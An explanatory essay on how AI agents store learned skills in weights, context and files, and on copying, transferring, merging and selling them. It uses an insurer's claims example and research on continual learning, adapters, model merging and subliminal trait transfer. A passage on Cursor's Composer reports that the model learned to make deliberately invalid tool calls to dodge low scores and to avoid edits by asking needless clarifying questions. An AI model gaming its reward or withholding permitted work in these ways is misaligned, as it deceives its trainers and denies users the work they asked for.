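# Copying, transferring and selling the skills that AI instances learn

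## Where an AI keeps what it has learned

Many firms now use AI systems to answer customers, write software or process forms, and these systems can get better at their jobs as they work. A skill is a learned ability to do a class of tasks well. While a human expert's skills stay with that person for life, the owner of an AI system can duplicate the software and may be able to pass its skills to the copy, to a quite different system or to a buyer. How well that works depends mostly on where in the system the skills are stored.

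### Model, instance, context and harness

The core of an AI system is a model, a program that takes an input, usually text, and produces an output. Nearly all current models are neural networks, whose abilities depend on their weights, the numbers that set how strongly each node acts on others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes training as the repeated adjustment of these weights on examples. The weights normally do not change after release, even when customers talk to the model, and every customer uses the same weights. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026), which reviews several hundred papers and regulatory documents, defines the model as the trained weights and the network's architecture, and treats the other components as part of the wider system.

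An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own conversation, memory and tools. An insurer might run two hundred instances at once on a single base model, the trained model they all start from. Similar instances are those that share a base model, even if they do different jobs.

The continuing conversation, with its notes and tools, makes an instance the same one from hour to hour, whatever hardware it runs on. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) ask which entity a language model's mental states would belong to, if it has any, which requires them to separate the candidates carefully. One conversation may run on a server in New York for one step and in Texas for the next, while a single chip works on many conversations at once. Some services even switch models partway through a conversation.

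An instance's context is the text it has available while it works: instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents someone has supplied. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, by Claude's developer Anthropic, defines context as the set of tokens (words or fragments of words) that the model receives when it generates output. The model also computes many intermediate numbers from that text. By Beckmann and Butlin's count, Llama 3 70B draws on 64,000 separate streams of information from earlier positions when it reads its 101st token. Another machine with the same weights and text can rebuild those numbers, but the text itself is lost when the session ends unless something saves it. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before".

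The harness is the software around the model. It gives the model tools, files and instructions, carries out the model's actions and returns the results. A model in a harness can work as an agent, a system that plans and acts over many steps with little supervision. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is a harness, and Anthropic can replace the Claude model inside it with a newer one.

### Three places for a skill

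A model's weights hold what it learned in training, such as how to read an invoice, how to refuse politely and what an insurance excess is. The model can use these skills without looking anything up, and they often carry over to cases nobody foresaw. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) also lists the drawbacks. To change one fact, a developer has to retrain or edit the network, which risks damaging its other abilities. It is also hard to find out why the model behaved as it did, because the relevant knowledge is spread across billions of numbers. A firm can train a model further on its own cases (fine-tuning), or train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that holds a specialised ability. In *Continual learning for AI agents*, a post on the blog of the agent-software company LangChain, Chase (2026) notes that every user could in theory have a separate adapter,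 but in practice developers mostly train for the agent as a whole.

An instance can also pick up a skill inside its context. If it sees three settled claims, it may well settle the fourth in the same way. It needs saved memory to keep that ability after the session ends. Anthropic's *Memory tool* is a typical arrangement. It gives Claude a directory that persists between conversations, where Claude can create, read, update and delete files. Some agents write such notes as they work, while others have a separate job that later extracts lessons from recent logs. According to Chase, the documentation for the agent OpenClaw calls this "dreaming". Zhou and colleagues separate records of particular cases from general knowledge drawn from many cases. They also keep knowledge about particular users separate, because it needs its own rules on privacy and retention.

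An AI can also keep what it has learned in files and tools outside the instance, including databases, calculators, the harness's own code and skill files. Skill files are folders of instructions, scripts and reference material that an agent loads when a task calls for them, as in the Agent Skills format that Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* introduced. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) describes written procedures as something people can inspect and other agents and models can reuse, where before they were one agent's private state. Engineers often call the folder itself a "skill", as Ding, Zhou and colleagues do in *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (2026). That usage obscures a difference that matters a lot for copying and selling, because the same ability can sit in a model's weights without any folder.

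The line between a saved note and a skill file is blurry, since both are text on a disk. Zhou and colleagues draw it where a pattern that recurs in case records becomes explicit guidance for reuse. Chase instead counts skill files as part of the context, because they configure an agent from outside its harness. The label matters less than whether another instance, with none of the same history, could use the text.

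### A thousand insurance claims

For example, an instance that has handled 1,000 household claims for one insurer has learned the company's rules, the exceptions to those rules, and how particular members of staff like things done. The details in this table are imaginary, but current agents do store what they learn in the places listed.

| What the instance has or knows | Where it sits | Does a fresh instance of the same model have it? |
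|---|---|---|
| Reading invoices, arithmetic, general insurance terms | Weights | Yes, from the start |
| "Water damage above £5,000 needs a surveyor" | Skill file, or the insurer's rule book | Yes, once someone attaches the file |
| "Skip the surveyor if our own contractor did the repair" | Saved notes | Only with the notes |
| Why a manager reversed the decision on claim 412 | Case record in saved memory | Only with the record |
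| One manager wants two lines, another wants the full working | Saved notes about staff | Only with the notes, and useless at another firm |
| Half-finished reasoning on claim 1,001 | Context | No, unless the session log survives |
| A check that compares repair quotes with local prices | Script in the tool set | Yes, once someone connects the tool |
| Permission to pay claimants | Credentials outside the model | Only if the insurer grants it again |

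In this set-up, only the first row is stored in the weights, and it was there before the first claim arrived. Everything the instance learned from the insurer is stored outside them. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, write this as θₜ = θ₀, meaning that the weights after any number of sessions equal the weights at the start, unless someone trains them. They compare the saved notes to a diary, which helps a person when they think to consult it, while a lesson they have absorbed is available to them in any situation.

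A human claims handler, by contrast, has a changed brain after 1,000 claims, and much of what changed never reached paper. Xu and colleagues cite a classic finding that physics novices sort problems by surface features, such as an inclined plane, while experts sort them by principle, such as conservation of energy. Practice had reorganised what the experts knew. An insurer that wants a second handler as good as the first has to train one, and the training takes about as long the second time. Anthropic likens writing a skill file to putting together an onboarding guide for a new hire, which is a fair comparison except that the new hire still needs months of practice after reading the guide. With an AI system, the insurer can start a second instance from the first one's notes, but it loses anything the first instance noticed and never recorded, unless somebody can recover it from the logs.

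How much does an instance lose by keeping its learning in notes? Xu and colleagues offer a calculation. Suppose the insurer's practice has *k* elements (rules, exceptions, types of damage), that each claim turns on a pair of them, and that the notes cover *n* of the *N* = *k*(*k* − 1)/2 possible pairs. Grant that the instance gets every covered pair right. On the rest it has to work out the answer from similar cases, and it succeeds at some rate *a*. Its accuracy over all pairs is then at most

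*n*/*N* + (1 − *n*/*N*) × *a*.

With 50 elements there are 1,225 pairs. If *a* is 60% and the insurer wants 90% accuracy, the notes must cover three quarters of the pairs, or 919, so 1,000 claims would suffice only if nearly every claim showed a new pair. With 100 elements, the notes must cover 3,713 pairs. Training a model on the cases can avoid this growth, because the number of examples it needs depends on how complicated the underlying rule is, not on how many pairs exist.

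The result depends on its assumption about *a*. Xu and colleagues accept that the bound disappears if the instance can read the notes, grasp the rule behind them and reach 90% on new combinations. They also concede that nobody has yet tested the claim on leading models with equal computing power on both sides. The loss is probably small for an insurer whose exceptions follow from a principle that fits in a paragraph, but it would be larger where the practice is complicated and no one has managed to state it.

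Storing this kind of learning in weights also has problems. *Route to Remember* (2026) describes an experiment that trained a user's history into a model's weights so that the model would not have to reread notes on every turn. The model recalled recent facts well but older ones less well, and it could not tell when a fact had never been recorded. The second failure is serious in a claims office, where "we have no exception for this" is often the right answer. The researchers' remedy was a hybrid in which the model answers from its weights and the answer is then checked against a text store. For robots and other agents with bodies, *Externalise the Memory* (2026) calls the question of where to store experience "old and unresolved". In office work, the current default is to store it as text outside the model, which makes much of the learning easier to move.

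### Copying, transferring, merging and selling

If the insurer wants more from its experienced instance than the work of one instance, it has four options, which people often confuse.

Copying duplicates the whole instance, with its base model, saved memory, files and harness. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a design in which this can involve very little. A log outside the harness records everything that happens in a session, and if the harness crashes, a new one fetches the log and resumes from the last event. Anthropic built this for recovery, but two harnesses started from two copies of one log would be two instances with the same past. They would begin to differ as soon as they received different claims. The login credentials sit in a separate vault that the agent cannot reach, so a copy would know how to pay a claimant but might not have the access to do it.

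Transferring moves one skill from an instance to another system, which may use a different base model, without moving the rest of what the instance has learned. Merging combines what several separately trained copies have learned into one model or library. Selling lets another party pay to use a skill, and it depends on control at least as much as on engineering.

Succeeding at one of these doesn't guarantee succeeding at another. The insurer can successfully copy its instance for a second office, then fail to move the same skill to a rival company's model because some of the notes were about the old model rather than insurance. Anthropic had a mild version of this problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to end tasks too early as it neared its context limit, so engineers added resets to the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't do this in the same harness, which made the resets unnecessary.

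Skills can also be transferred when the instance that learned them can't be copied. An insurer that rents a closed model can give a partner firm a two-page file of rules about water damage, even though it doesn't have the model's weights and could hardly share an instance whose memory is full of claimants' medical details.

Merging, unlike copying or transfer, has to deal with disagreement between copies. For example, the Leeds copy may have learned to waive the surveyor for trusted contractors, while the Bristol copy, after a bad experience, has learned never to do so. Each copy works in its own office. Ding and colleagues report that growing libraries of skill files tend to accumulate conflicting contents, and they describe one system, Trace2Skill, that merges fixes from many runs into a single file without conflicts. Software can detect that Leeds and Bristol disagree, but a manager may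 have to decide which is right, because that is a question about the insurer's policy.

A skill can be hard to sell even when it is easy to transfer. The first buyer of a file of rules could easily pass it on to everybody else. The notes on which manager likes two-line summaries would transfer perfectly, but nobody would buy them. The insurer could also sell the skill without transferring it, by letting other firms send in claims and returning decisions. Another problem is whether the skill can be cleanly separated from the customer data behind it, and regulators may not accept the seller's view. Sun and colleagues recount how the facial-recognition company Clearview AI argued that its algorithm was a neutral component, separate from its database. The company kept operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia, mostly because privacy laws differ.

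Before the insurer can put a value on those 1,000 claims, it needs to know whether the skill can move, and into which systems. It also needs to know how much work packaging takes, meaning the work of turning what one instance has learned into a form another can use, including whatever the instance does well but has never spelled out. Finally, it needs to know whom it can prevent from using the result.

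## Copying a trained instance and combining what many copies learn

The insurer's simplest option is to copy its experienced instance whole, so nobody has to work out which notes or files hold the skill.

### What a working copy needs

A copy needs the same weights as the original. An insurer that rents a closed model can't copy the weights itself, but the provider can start another instance on them for as long as it offers that version of the model. The insurer has to supply everything it keeps outside the weights, including the session log if any claims are half finished. A copy that lacks some of this may seem to work well for weeks. Without the case records, for instance, it would handle ordinary claims as well as the original does but mishandle the rare one that resembles claim 412.

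The copy also needs its own permission to pay claimants. It could use the original's login, but then the audit trail couldn't show which instance paid whom. If both instances start with open claim 1,001 in their context, both may pay it, so the insurer has to assign each open claim to one of them.

Some of the trust an instance has earned carries over to its copy. Suppose managers checked the original's first 1,000 decisions and then let it settle claims below £2,000 alone. Those checks are also evidence about the copy, at least on similar claims, and probably better evidence than a reference letter gives about a new employee. The managers still have to decide whether to extend the permission to the copy. Relationships carry over least. A contractor who has dealt with the original for a year and answers its messages within the hour may treat the copy as a stranger.

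### Training one worker and running many

People worked through the consequences of copying a trained worker long before language models existed. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, supposes that engineers learn to scan a human brain and run a working model of it, called an upload or emulation, before anyone can write human-level AI from scratch. In one example, a contract lawyer agrees to be copied. The original keeps the job, spouse and possessions. The copy starts with none of these, but it knows contract law. It needs no childhood or law school, so it can borrow the price of its own hardware and repay the loan from its wages. Hanson argued that if even a few lawyers repeatedly agreed to be copied, pay in the trade would fall close to the lowest wage any of them would take, and a large share of all contract lawyers would be copies of one person. Hanson later wrote in *The Age of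 Em* that one could train an emulation for some job and "copy it a million times".

Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, extended the point to any mind that runs on a computer, including an AI that resembles no human. By the estimate Sotala used, raising an American child cost between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years, and the child might need two or three decades before doing productive work. Copying a digital mind costs only the hardware to run it. Sotala treated moving a single skill as a special case of copying a whole mind, but noted that copying requires enough hardware, while moving a skill requires a mind whose parts someone can separate and modify. This distinction has held up well for neural networks. Anyone with the files can duplicate a network without understanding it, but it is harder to find the part that stores what it learned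 about water damage.

In January 2025, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast about AI, applied the idea to companies in *What fully automated firms will look like*. He imagined Google with a million copies of its best engineers, "with all their skills, judgment, and tacit knowledge intact". A firm could also copy a whole team that had worked well together. Because it could spread the cost of training over thousands of copies, it could afford to give each one several doctorates' worth of expertise and a close knowledge of every system the company runs. Patel was describing future AIs that can do nearly anything a person can, and he gave this picture only a 25% chance of being roughly right.

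All of this relies on an argument that copying turns training into a one-time cost. Its premises are easier to judge separately:

1. The skill sits in something a computer can duplicate. For an AI instance this is true of whatever sits in weights, notes and files. It is false of skill that depends on being known to particular people.
2. Duplicating it costs far less than acquiring it did. This is true too, by a wide margin.
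3. The copy does as well in its new post as the original did in the old one. Here the argument is weaker. Hanson conceded that each job is somewhat different, and that most learning in most jobs comes from watching and working with colleagues.
4. There is hardware to run the copies. A reader of Dwarkesh Podcast objected that all the AI clusters in the United States could then run only some tens of millions of agents around the clock. That is a large workforce, but much smaller than the one Patel's essay sketches, and each agent uses computing power that could go to another.
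5. The skill stays useful long enough to repay the training. Insurers change their policies, and a copy of last year's expert has last year's rules.

A little arithmetic shows which premises matter most. Let *F* be the cost of training the original, *a* the cost of fitting one copy to its new post, *c* the cost of running it and *n* the number of copies. The cost per copy is then

*F*/*n* + *a* + *c*.

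Say the insurer spent £100,000 supervising its instance through those 1,000 claims. Over 500 copies that comes to £200 each. If fitting a copy to a new office takes £3,000 of staff time, though, the fitting costs £1.5 million in total, fifteen times the original training. Only *F* is a one-time cost. If the rules change every year, the insurer pays *F* every year, but it still divides the bill by 500. Change over time therefore does less harm to the argument than differences between posts, and the argument works best for jobs that are alike everywhere. (When Patel writes that one more copy of a top engineer "costs pennies", that can only describe creating the copy. Running it costs *c*, as the same essay acknowledges by calling compute the limiting factor.)

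### What the copies learn afterwards

Copies start with what the original knew when it was copied, but they don't share what each learns later. If the Leeds copy discovers in March that a certain boiler model leaks at a particular joint, the Bristol copy still won't know this in June. After a year, each of the insurer's 500 instances would have seen only one five-hundredth of the group's new claims.

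In the essay, Patel treats merging as a separate power from copying, and arguably a greater one. Patel imagines a "mega-Sundar", named after Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai, that sends out specialised copies of itself and reabsorbs what they learn through written summaries, shared internal representations or precise edits to the weights. "Every bit of tacit knowledge" from millions of copies would then reach all the others. Patel offers no evidence that any of these methods could preserve so much, and the methods available now lose a good deal, in different ways.

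The cheapest way to combine what many copies learn is to have every copy write down its lessons and read the whole collection. But the collection can grow too large to read. If each claim leaves a log of 5,000 tokens, 500 copies that handle 1,000 claims each produce 2.5 billion tokens. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an overview from January 2026, gives the largest context windows (the most text a model can take in at once) as one to two million tokens. A window of one million tokens would hold the logs of 200 of the 500,000 claims, so a system has to condense the rest or search them for the few relevant to the current claim.

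*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the condensing loses for single agents. In one of its six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The column names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. An agent that remembers these quirks needs fewer exploratory queries per question. Halfway through, someone reorganises the database, and part of what the agent has learned becomes false.

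To separate learning from general ability, Asawa and colleagues ran each system twice, with its history and without, and defined the normalised gain as

(*r*ₛ − *r*₀) / (*r*ₘₐₓ − *r*₀),

where *r*ₛ is the average score with experience, *r*₀ the average score without it and *r*ₘₐₓ the best possible score. A gain of 100% would mean that experience had taught the agent everything it could. The best result was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context. The same model with a notepad, which it had to keep up to date itself, managed 18.2%. A system called ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons, reached 8.6% and cost more than any other. Agents also held on to early mistakes after feedback had shown that their answers were wrong.

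These models date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may keep better notes. Still, the result complicates any plan to merge 500 copies by pooling what they write. A single agent did best when it kept its whole history, but the full histories of 500 copies can't fit into a context.

The insurer could instead pool the logs and retrain the model on them. Retraining avoids the reading limit, but it can cause catastrophic forgetting, a severe loss of old abilities caused by new training. This happens because a network uses the same weights for many skills. Training on a winter of burst-pipe claims adjusts the weights to improve the model's handling of those claims, and nothing in that process protects its ability to handle theft claims, which depends on the same weights. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) traces the finding to experiments in 1989.

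Engineers can partly prevent a model from forgetting earlier skills when they train it on new ones. They can mix old examples into the new training data, penalise changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks, or train the updated network to keep imitating the old one's answers. They can also freeze the base model and put new learning in an adapter, though an article in Transformer says this works only for small changes. Where each office has trained its own copy, engineers can average the copies' weights. These methods are meant to avoid retraining a model on everything it already learned, so Transformer overstates the problem when it says developers must do that to update a model. The article itself describes some of the methods.

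Continual-learning methods can work well in narrow jobs. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, tested them on five years of maintenance data from the engineering company Bosch. The data covered 25 product configurations, which entered production one after another while the older ones stayed in use. Factory machines produce too much sensor data to keep it all. The methods designed to limit forgetting cut cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with alternatives such as ordinary fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration. A model that predicts when machines need maintenance has far fewer abilities to lose than a language model, so this result is weak evidence about whether an insurer could retrain a general-purpose assistant every month without damaging it.

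### Retraining on live use

At least one company already updates a language model's shared weights from its users' daily work. Cursor, which makes a code editor, does this with its programming model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the system, which uses reinforcement learning (RL) to strengthen whatever behaviour earns a high score. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's use of the current version and converts their reactions into scores. It then adjusts all the model's weights, tests the new version for lost abilities and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours, so what the model learns from some users in the morning can reach all users by the evening.

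In a comparison tested on live users, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the codebase, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the model responded 10.3% faster. These improvements are modest, but they came from real work, and Cursor can repeat the process several times a day.

This is a form of merging, since one set of weights learns from the experience of many instances, but it mostly learns what users have in common. The scores are so noisy that Jackson and colleagues need large batches to see any progress, and one firm's unusual coding conventions would presumably be lost in the average. Jackson and colleagues were still exploring how to tailor Composer to particular organisations. The insurer would also struggle to imitate the method. Its half a million claims produce 2.5 billion tokens, which might be enough for only one cycle. Feedback would be slower too,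 since a claimant may take months to dispute a settlement, whereas a programmer usually reacts to an edit within an hour.

The model also learned two unwanted behaviors. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call (such as a malformed request to read a file or run a command). Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately when a task was likely to go badly, because this let it avoid a low score. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. This second behavior would have sharply reduced how often it edited code. Cursor fixed both by changing how it scored the model. Any such fault reaches every user along with the improvements.

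### The dispute over continual learning

Continual learning means lasting improvement from experience after deployment, and researchers disagree about how much AI is held back by being weak at it. In June 2025 Patel called its absence a "huge huge problem". Patel based this argument, which Interconnects quotes at length, on more than a hundred hours of trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays for the podcast. Patel rated them five out of ten at these jobs, but was more bothered that they didn't get better. In Patel's experience, rewriting the instructions produced nothing like the improvement of a human employee. If Patel is right, the case for copying is weaker too, because a firm can't copy an expert instance if none of its instances ever becomes an expert.

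Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, replied that Patel had mistaken "a systems problem" for a learning problem. Lambert argued that hardly anyone has given a model all the relevant material from their job in a form it can read. Lambert had never tried it either, although Lambert's own published writing would come to roughly 500,000 tokens, which already fitted into some models' context. With longer contexts, better retrieval and stronger reasoning, Lambert expected the result to be indistinguishable from continual learning, perhaps by 2027, without any change to the weights after release. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in Transformer, replied that even models that never gained the ability to learn continually would transform the economy, presumably because people would rearrange work around what the models can do.

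Part of the disagreement is over the definition of learning. Transformer defines it as a change in a model's weights, which excludes notes. *Continual Learning Exam* counts any lasting change to the weights θ or to the stored state *s* outside them, and treats the frozen model as the case where an update takes (θ, *s*) to (θ, *s*′). The choice of definition doesn't matter to the insurer, which wants to know whether claim 1,001 goes better because of the first thousand.

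Tests from 2026 partly support both sides on that question. In Asawa and colleagues' experiments, full context beat the specialised memory systems, much as Lambert would have predicted, but it captured only a quarter of the available improvement. *AhaBench* (2026) uses tasks that involve explaining a hidden story, and it varies the earlier experience while keeping the later test the same. Earlier experience helped some models, most clearly Qwen 3.6 Plus, but every model lost much of the gain it had shown with hints once the hints were removed.

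*Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, is closer to office work. It has 120 tasks from 89 professional roles, and each task has five levels that build on one another. The best system, Claude Code running Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels and finished all five in 23.3% of tasks. When agents received feedback on a failed submission and could try once more, the median improvement was 5.3 percentage points. The 47.7% pass rate probably understates how well the system learns, because a system that fails one level can't attempt the later ones, and some levels may simply be hard. The small gain from feedback is better evidence of how well agents learn, because most employees learn a job through feedback.

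Forecasts from AI companies have been more optimistic. Transformer reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought the problem was less difficult than it seems, and that Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution during 2026. No result from the autumn's public tests looks like such a solution, but these tests keep the models' weights frozen, so they can't rule out progress on training methods inside the companies. EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026) describes a record of a May investor meeting where DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, apparently called the problem central to the company's research. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the record is genuine.

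New designs might let a model learn new information without overwriting the old. Google's Nested Learning attempts this by giving a network some layers that change quickly and others that change slowly. Its test model, HOPE, had at most 1.3 billion weights, a tiny fraction of a leading model's. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the method probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less". The computer scientist Yejin Choi has warned that if models do keep changing after release, safety tests done beforehand may no longer apply.

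### Five hundred copies of one claims handler

If the insurer runs 500 copies of its experienced instance, they can all apply the surveyor rule and its exceptions from the first morning, which no group of 500 new human trainees could do. They also share every mistake the original had learned.

Suppose an insurance claims handler has a 2% chance of misunderstanding one clause, for example by treating a leak from a neighbour's flat as excluded. Among 500 people who learned the job separately, about ten would get it wrong. If the handlers are instead 500 copies of one AI instance, there is a 2% chance that they all get it wrong and a 98% chance that none does. If the clause affects one claim in 200 and each handler settles 1,000 claims a month, the people would make around 50 wrong decisions in a typical month, while the copies would make either none or 2,500. The long-run average is 50 in both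 cases, but an insurer can deal with 50 complaints routinely, whereas 2,500 wrongful refusals would probably lead the regulator to intervene.

A second opinion is also a weaker safeguard when it comes from a copy. Two people who trained separately would both misread the clause one time in 2,500. A copy that reviews another copy's decision misreads the clause whenever the first one does, one time in 50, so the review doesn't catch this kind of error. It can still catch accidental slips, such as a misread invoice. A reviewer with a different base model and its own notes would do better, but only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes.

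One advantage of shared errors over scattered ones is that they show up in totals. Cursor watched the overall rate of editing, noticed that Composer had a habit of avoiding edits, and corrected it everywhere with one change to the scoring. The insurer could likewise fix all 500 copies overnight by correcting a single note, while a human office would need to find the ten confused handlers and retrain them. But the insurer has to notice the error first, and although claimants who get too little will complain, most who get too much won't, so a shared habit of overpaying could last for years.

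Merging makes this harder because it removes the differences between copies that would reveal an error. If the Bristol copy wrongly concludes that a contractor is dishonest, and the insurer adds that lesson to the common notes, the 499 other copies will start turning away an honest firm, and no office will see that its repairs are fine. The insurer could first try each new lesson on ten copies and compare their results with those of the rest, much as Cursor tests a new version before releasing it.

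Copies might also fail to find better ways of doing a job. Hanson expected families of copies to be at a disadvantage in creative trades because they think alike. A reader of Patel's essay asked whether science would be better off as "a 400-year swarm of Isaac Newtons". In claims handling, sameness mostly helps, since two customers with the same kind of burst pipe should get the same answer. Hanson also thought standardised workers would find it easier to build a reputation. The insurer might still want a few of its 500 copies to try a different routine, such as phoning the claimant before reading the file, because if they all follow the original's routine, it will never find out whether that routine is any good.

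## Moving a skill held in weights to another model

So far the insurer's instance has stored what it learned as text, because nobody has trained its weights. Suppose the insurer now takes an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and run, and fine-tunes it on 50,000 settled claims. The fine-tuned model handles water damage well without notes, and its skill consists of small changes to a very large set of numbers. The insurer can still copy the whole model, but it may want to move only the water-damage skill into another model, such as a newer one or one that a partner firm runs. Whether that works depends mostly on how closely the two models are related.

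### Adapters

Most of a language model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. Each matrix *W* multiplies a list of numbers *x*, the activations that arrive from earlier in the network, to give an output *Wx*. Full fine-tuning can change every entry of every matrix. *LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which leaves *W* alone and trains a small correction to it:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*.

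Suppose *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. At a rank of 8, *A* has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and *B* has 4,096 rows and 8 columns. *A* reduces the 4,096 inputs to 8 numbers, and *B* turns those 8 into a correction to all 4,096 outputs. The correction can respond to only eight patterns in the input, but it needs far fewer numbers than *W*, which has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 entries. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives this width and rank as examples, and by its formula *A* and *B* together have 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 entries, or 1/256 as many.

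Low-rank adaptation stores the correction to a weight matrix as a pair of much smaller matrices. At two bytes per number, the pair takes about 130 kilobytes instead of 34 megabytes. A full adapter contains one pair for each matrix it corrects. In *Heirloom*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained rank-16 adapters for a phone-sized model with 1.7 billion weights. Each adapter held 17.4 million numbers and took 35 megabytes, about 1% of the base model's size. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, low-rank adaptation cut the number of trained weights by a factor of 10,000. On the four models in the original paper, it did about as well as full fine-tuning or better.

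The insurer could therefore keep one base model and thirty adapters, for theft, subsidence, burst pipes and so on, and email any adapter to the Bristol office. The office would need the same base model to use it.

### Adding and averaging

Fine-tuning moves a model's weights from θ_pre to θ_ft. The difference,

τ = θ_ft − θ_pre,

is called a task vector. An adapter is already a task vector in compressed form, since *BA* is exactly the difference it makes to each matrix. In 2022 several groups found that simple arithmetic on such differences works surprisingly well.

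Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, fine-tuned CLIP, an image-recognition model, 72 times on the same labelled photographs with different training settings. The best of the 72 models classified 80.38% of test images correctly, and an average of all 72 sets of weights scored 79.97%. When the researchers started from the best model and added each of the others to the average only if accuracy on held-out images did not fall, they reached 81.03%. Averaging works here because models fine-tuned from the same starting point tend to end up in the same "basin", a region of possible weights where error is low throughout, so the average of two good models is usually good too.

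Those 72 models had all learned the same task. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, combined different ones. They fine-tuned CLIP separately on eight tasks, such as recognising traffic signs and classifying satellite pictures, and added the task vectors to the base model:

θ_new = θ_pre + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + …),

where λ is a scaling factor that they chose on held-out data. With two tasks, the combined model kept on average 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy. With all eight, the best combination kept 91.2%. Subtraction worked too. Fine-tuning a version of GPT-2 on toxic comments gave a "toxicity" vector, and subtracting it cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8% with little harm to the model's general ability to predict text. The gains from other people's vectors were less impressive. Ilharco and colleagues searched 427 public versions of a text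 model, T5, for ones that would help on four language tasks, and average accuracy rose from 78.1% to 78.6%.

Addition works only if the vectors mostly don't interfere with each other. Ilharco and colleagues found that vectors for different tasks were nearly at right angles, and *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, treats this as a critical assumption of the method. The assumption fails where the insurer's Leeds and Bristol copies have conflicting rules about trusted contractors. If each office has trained its own rule into its copy's weights, the two changes roughly cancel. The merged model then does whatever the base model would have done, a policy neither office chose.

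A related method, *Branch-Train-Merge* (Li, Gururangan and colleagues, 2022), also did better with specialists. It trains separate language models on different kinds of text, such as legal and scientific writing, starting each new model from existing ones and adding it to a shared set. The set predicted text better than a single model trained with the same amount of compute, but dividing the text at random among the models did not work well. An insurer would probably gain more from combining a flood specialist and a theft specialist than from combining copies trained at two offices with the same mixture of claims.

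### Why the base model has to match

All of this arithmetic assumes that a given weight does the same job in both models. If two models began training from different random weights, that is generally false, even if they have the same shape and end up equally capable.

Suppose two small networks, *M* and *N*, each have two internal units and classify insurance claims perfectly as water damage or theft. In *M*, unit 1 responds to water damage and unit 2 to theft. In *N*, which was trained from a different random start, the roles are reversed. The insurer trains an adapter on *M* that strengthens the link from unit 1 to "send a surveyor", so that water claims get a surveyor. If the insurer attaches the same adapter to *N*, theft claims get the surveyor instead. Averaging the weights of *M* and *N* is worse still, because each unit then responds equally to water damage and theft, and the network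 can't tell them apart.

The general version takes one line of algebra. Let a network compute *W*₂ *f*(*W*₁*x*), where *f* acts on each internal unit separately, and let *P* be a matrix that reorders the units. Then

*W*₂*P*ᵀ *f*(*PW*₁*x*) = *W*₂ *f*(*W*₁*x*)

for every input *x*. The reordered network behaves identically, but a correction *D* to *W*₂ has to become *DP*ᵀ to have the same effect in it. Anyone who knows *P* can make the conversion. In practice nobody does, and two real networks differ by more than the order of their units. One may spread over hundreds of units what the other keeps in a few, and some of what one has learned may have no counterpart in the other.

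Fine-tuned siblings avoid the problem because fine-tuning usually changes the base model only a little, so unit 1 still responds to water damage in all of them. Further training of the base model gradually brings the problem back. Dinh, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain why in *GRAFT*, using the formula above. The adapter's contribution is *BAx*, and *x* comes from the base model. If the base changes, the same *A* and *B* receive different inputs and produce a different correction from the one they were trained to make.

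### A test with numbers and animals

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues tested how much a shared base model matters. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, then asked it to continue lists of arbitrary numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything except numbers and fine-tuned a "student" on the rest. The student started from the same base model but didn't have the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, it often named the teacher's. The researchers called this subliminal learning.

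In later experiments on open-weight models, the effect was sometimes large. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 lists from a wolf-loving teacher. The share of its answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% at the best adapter rank, but most of the effect disappeared when the system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of the context) differed between training and testing. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) used 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher. A student trained on them through a rank-1 adapter named the cat as its favourite 87% of the time, compared with 3% after full fine-tuning.

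The numbers contain nothing about cats, so a student presumably picks up the preference because its weights are arranged like the teacher's. Cloud and colleagues argued theoretically that if both models start from the same weights, a training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student in a direction aligned with the teacher's own change. They also found no transfer between models that started from different weights.

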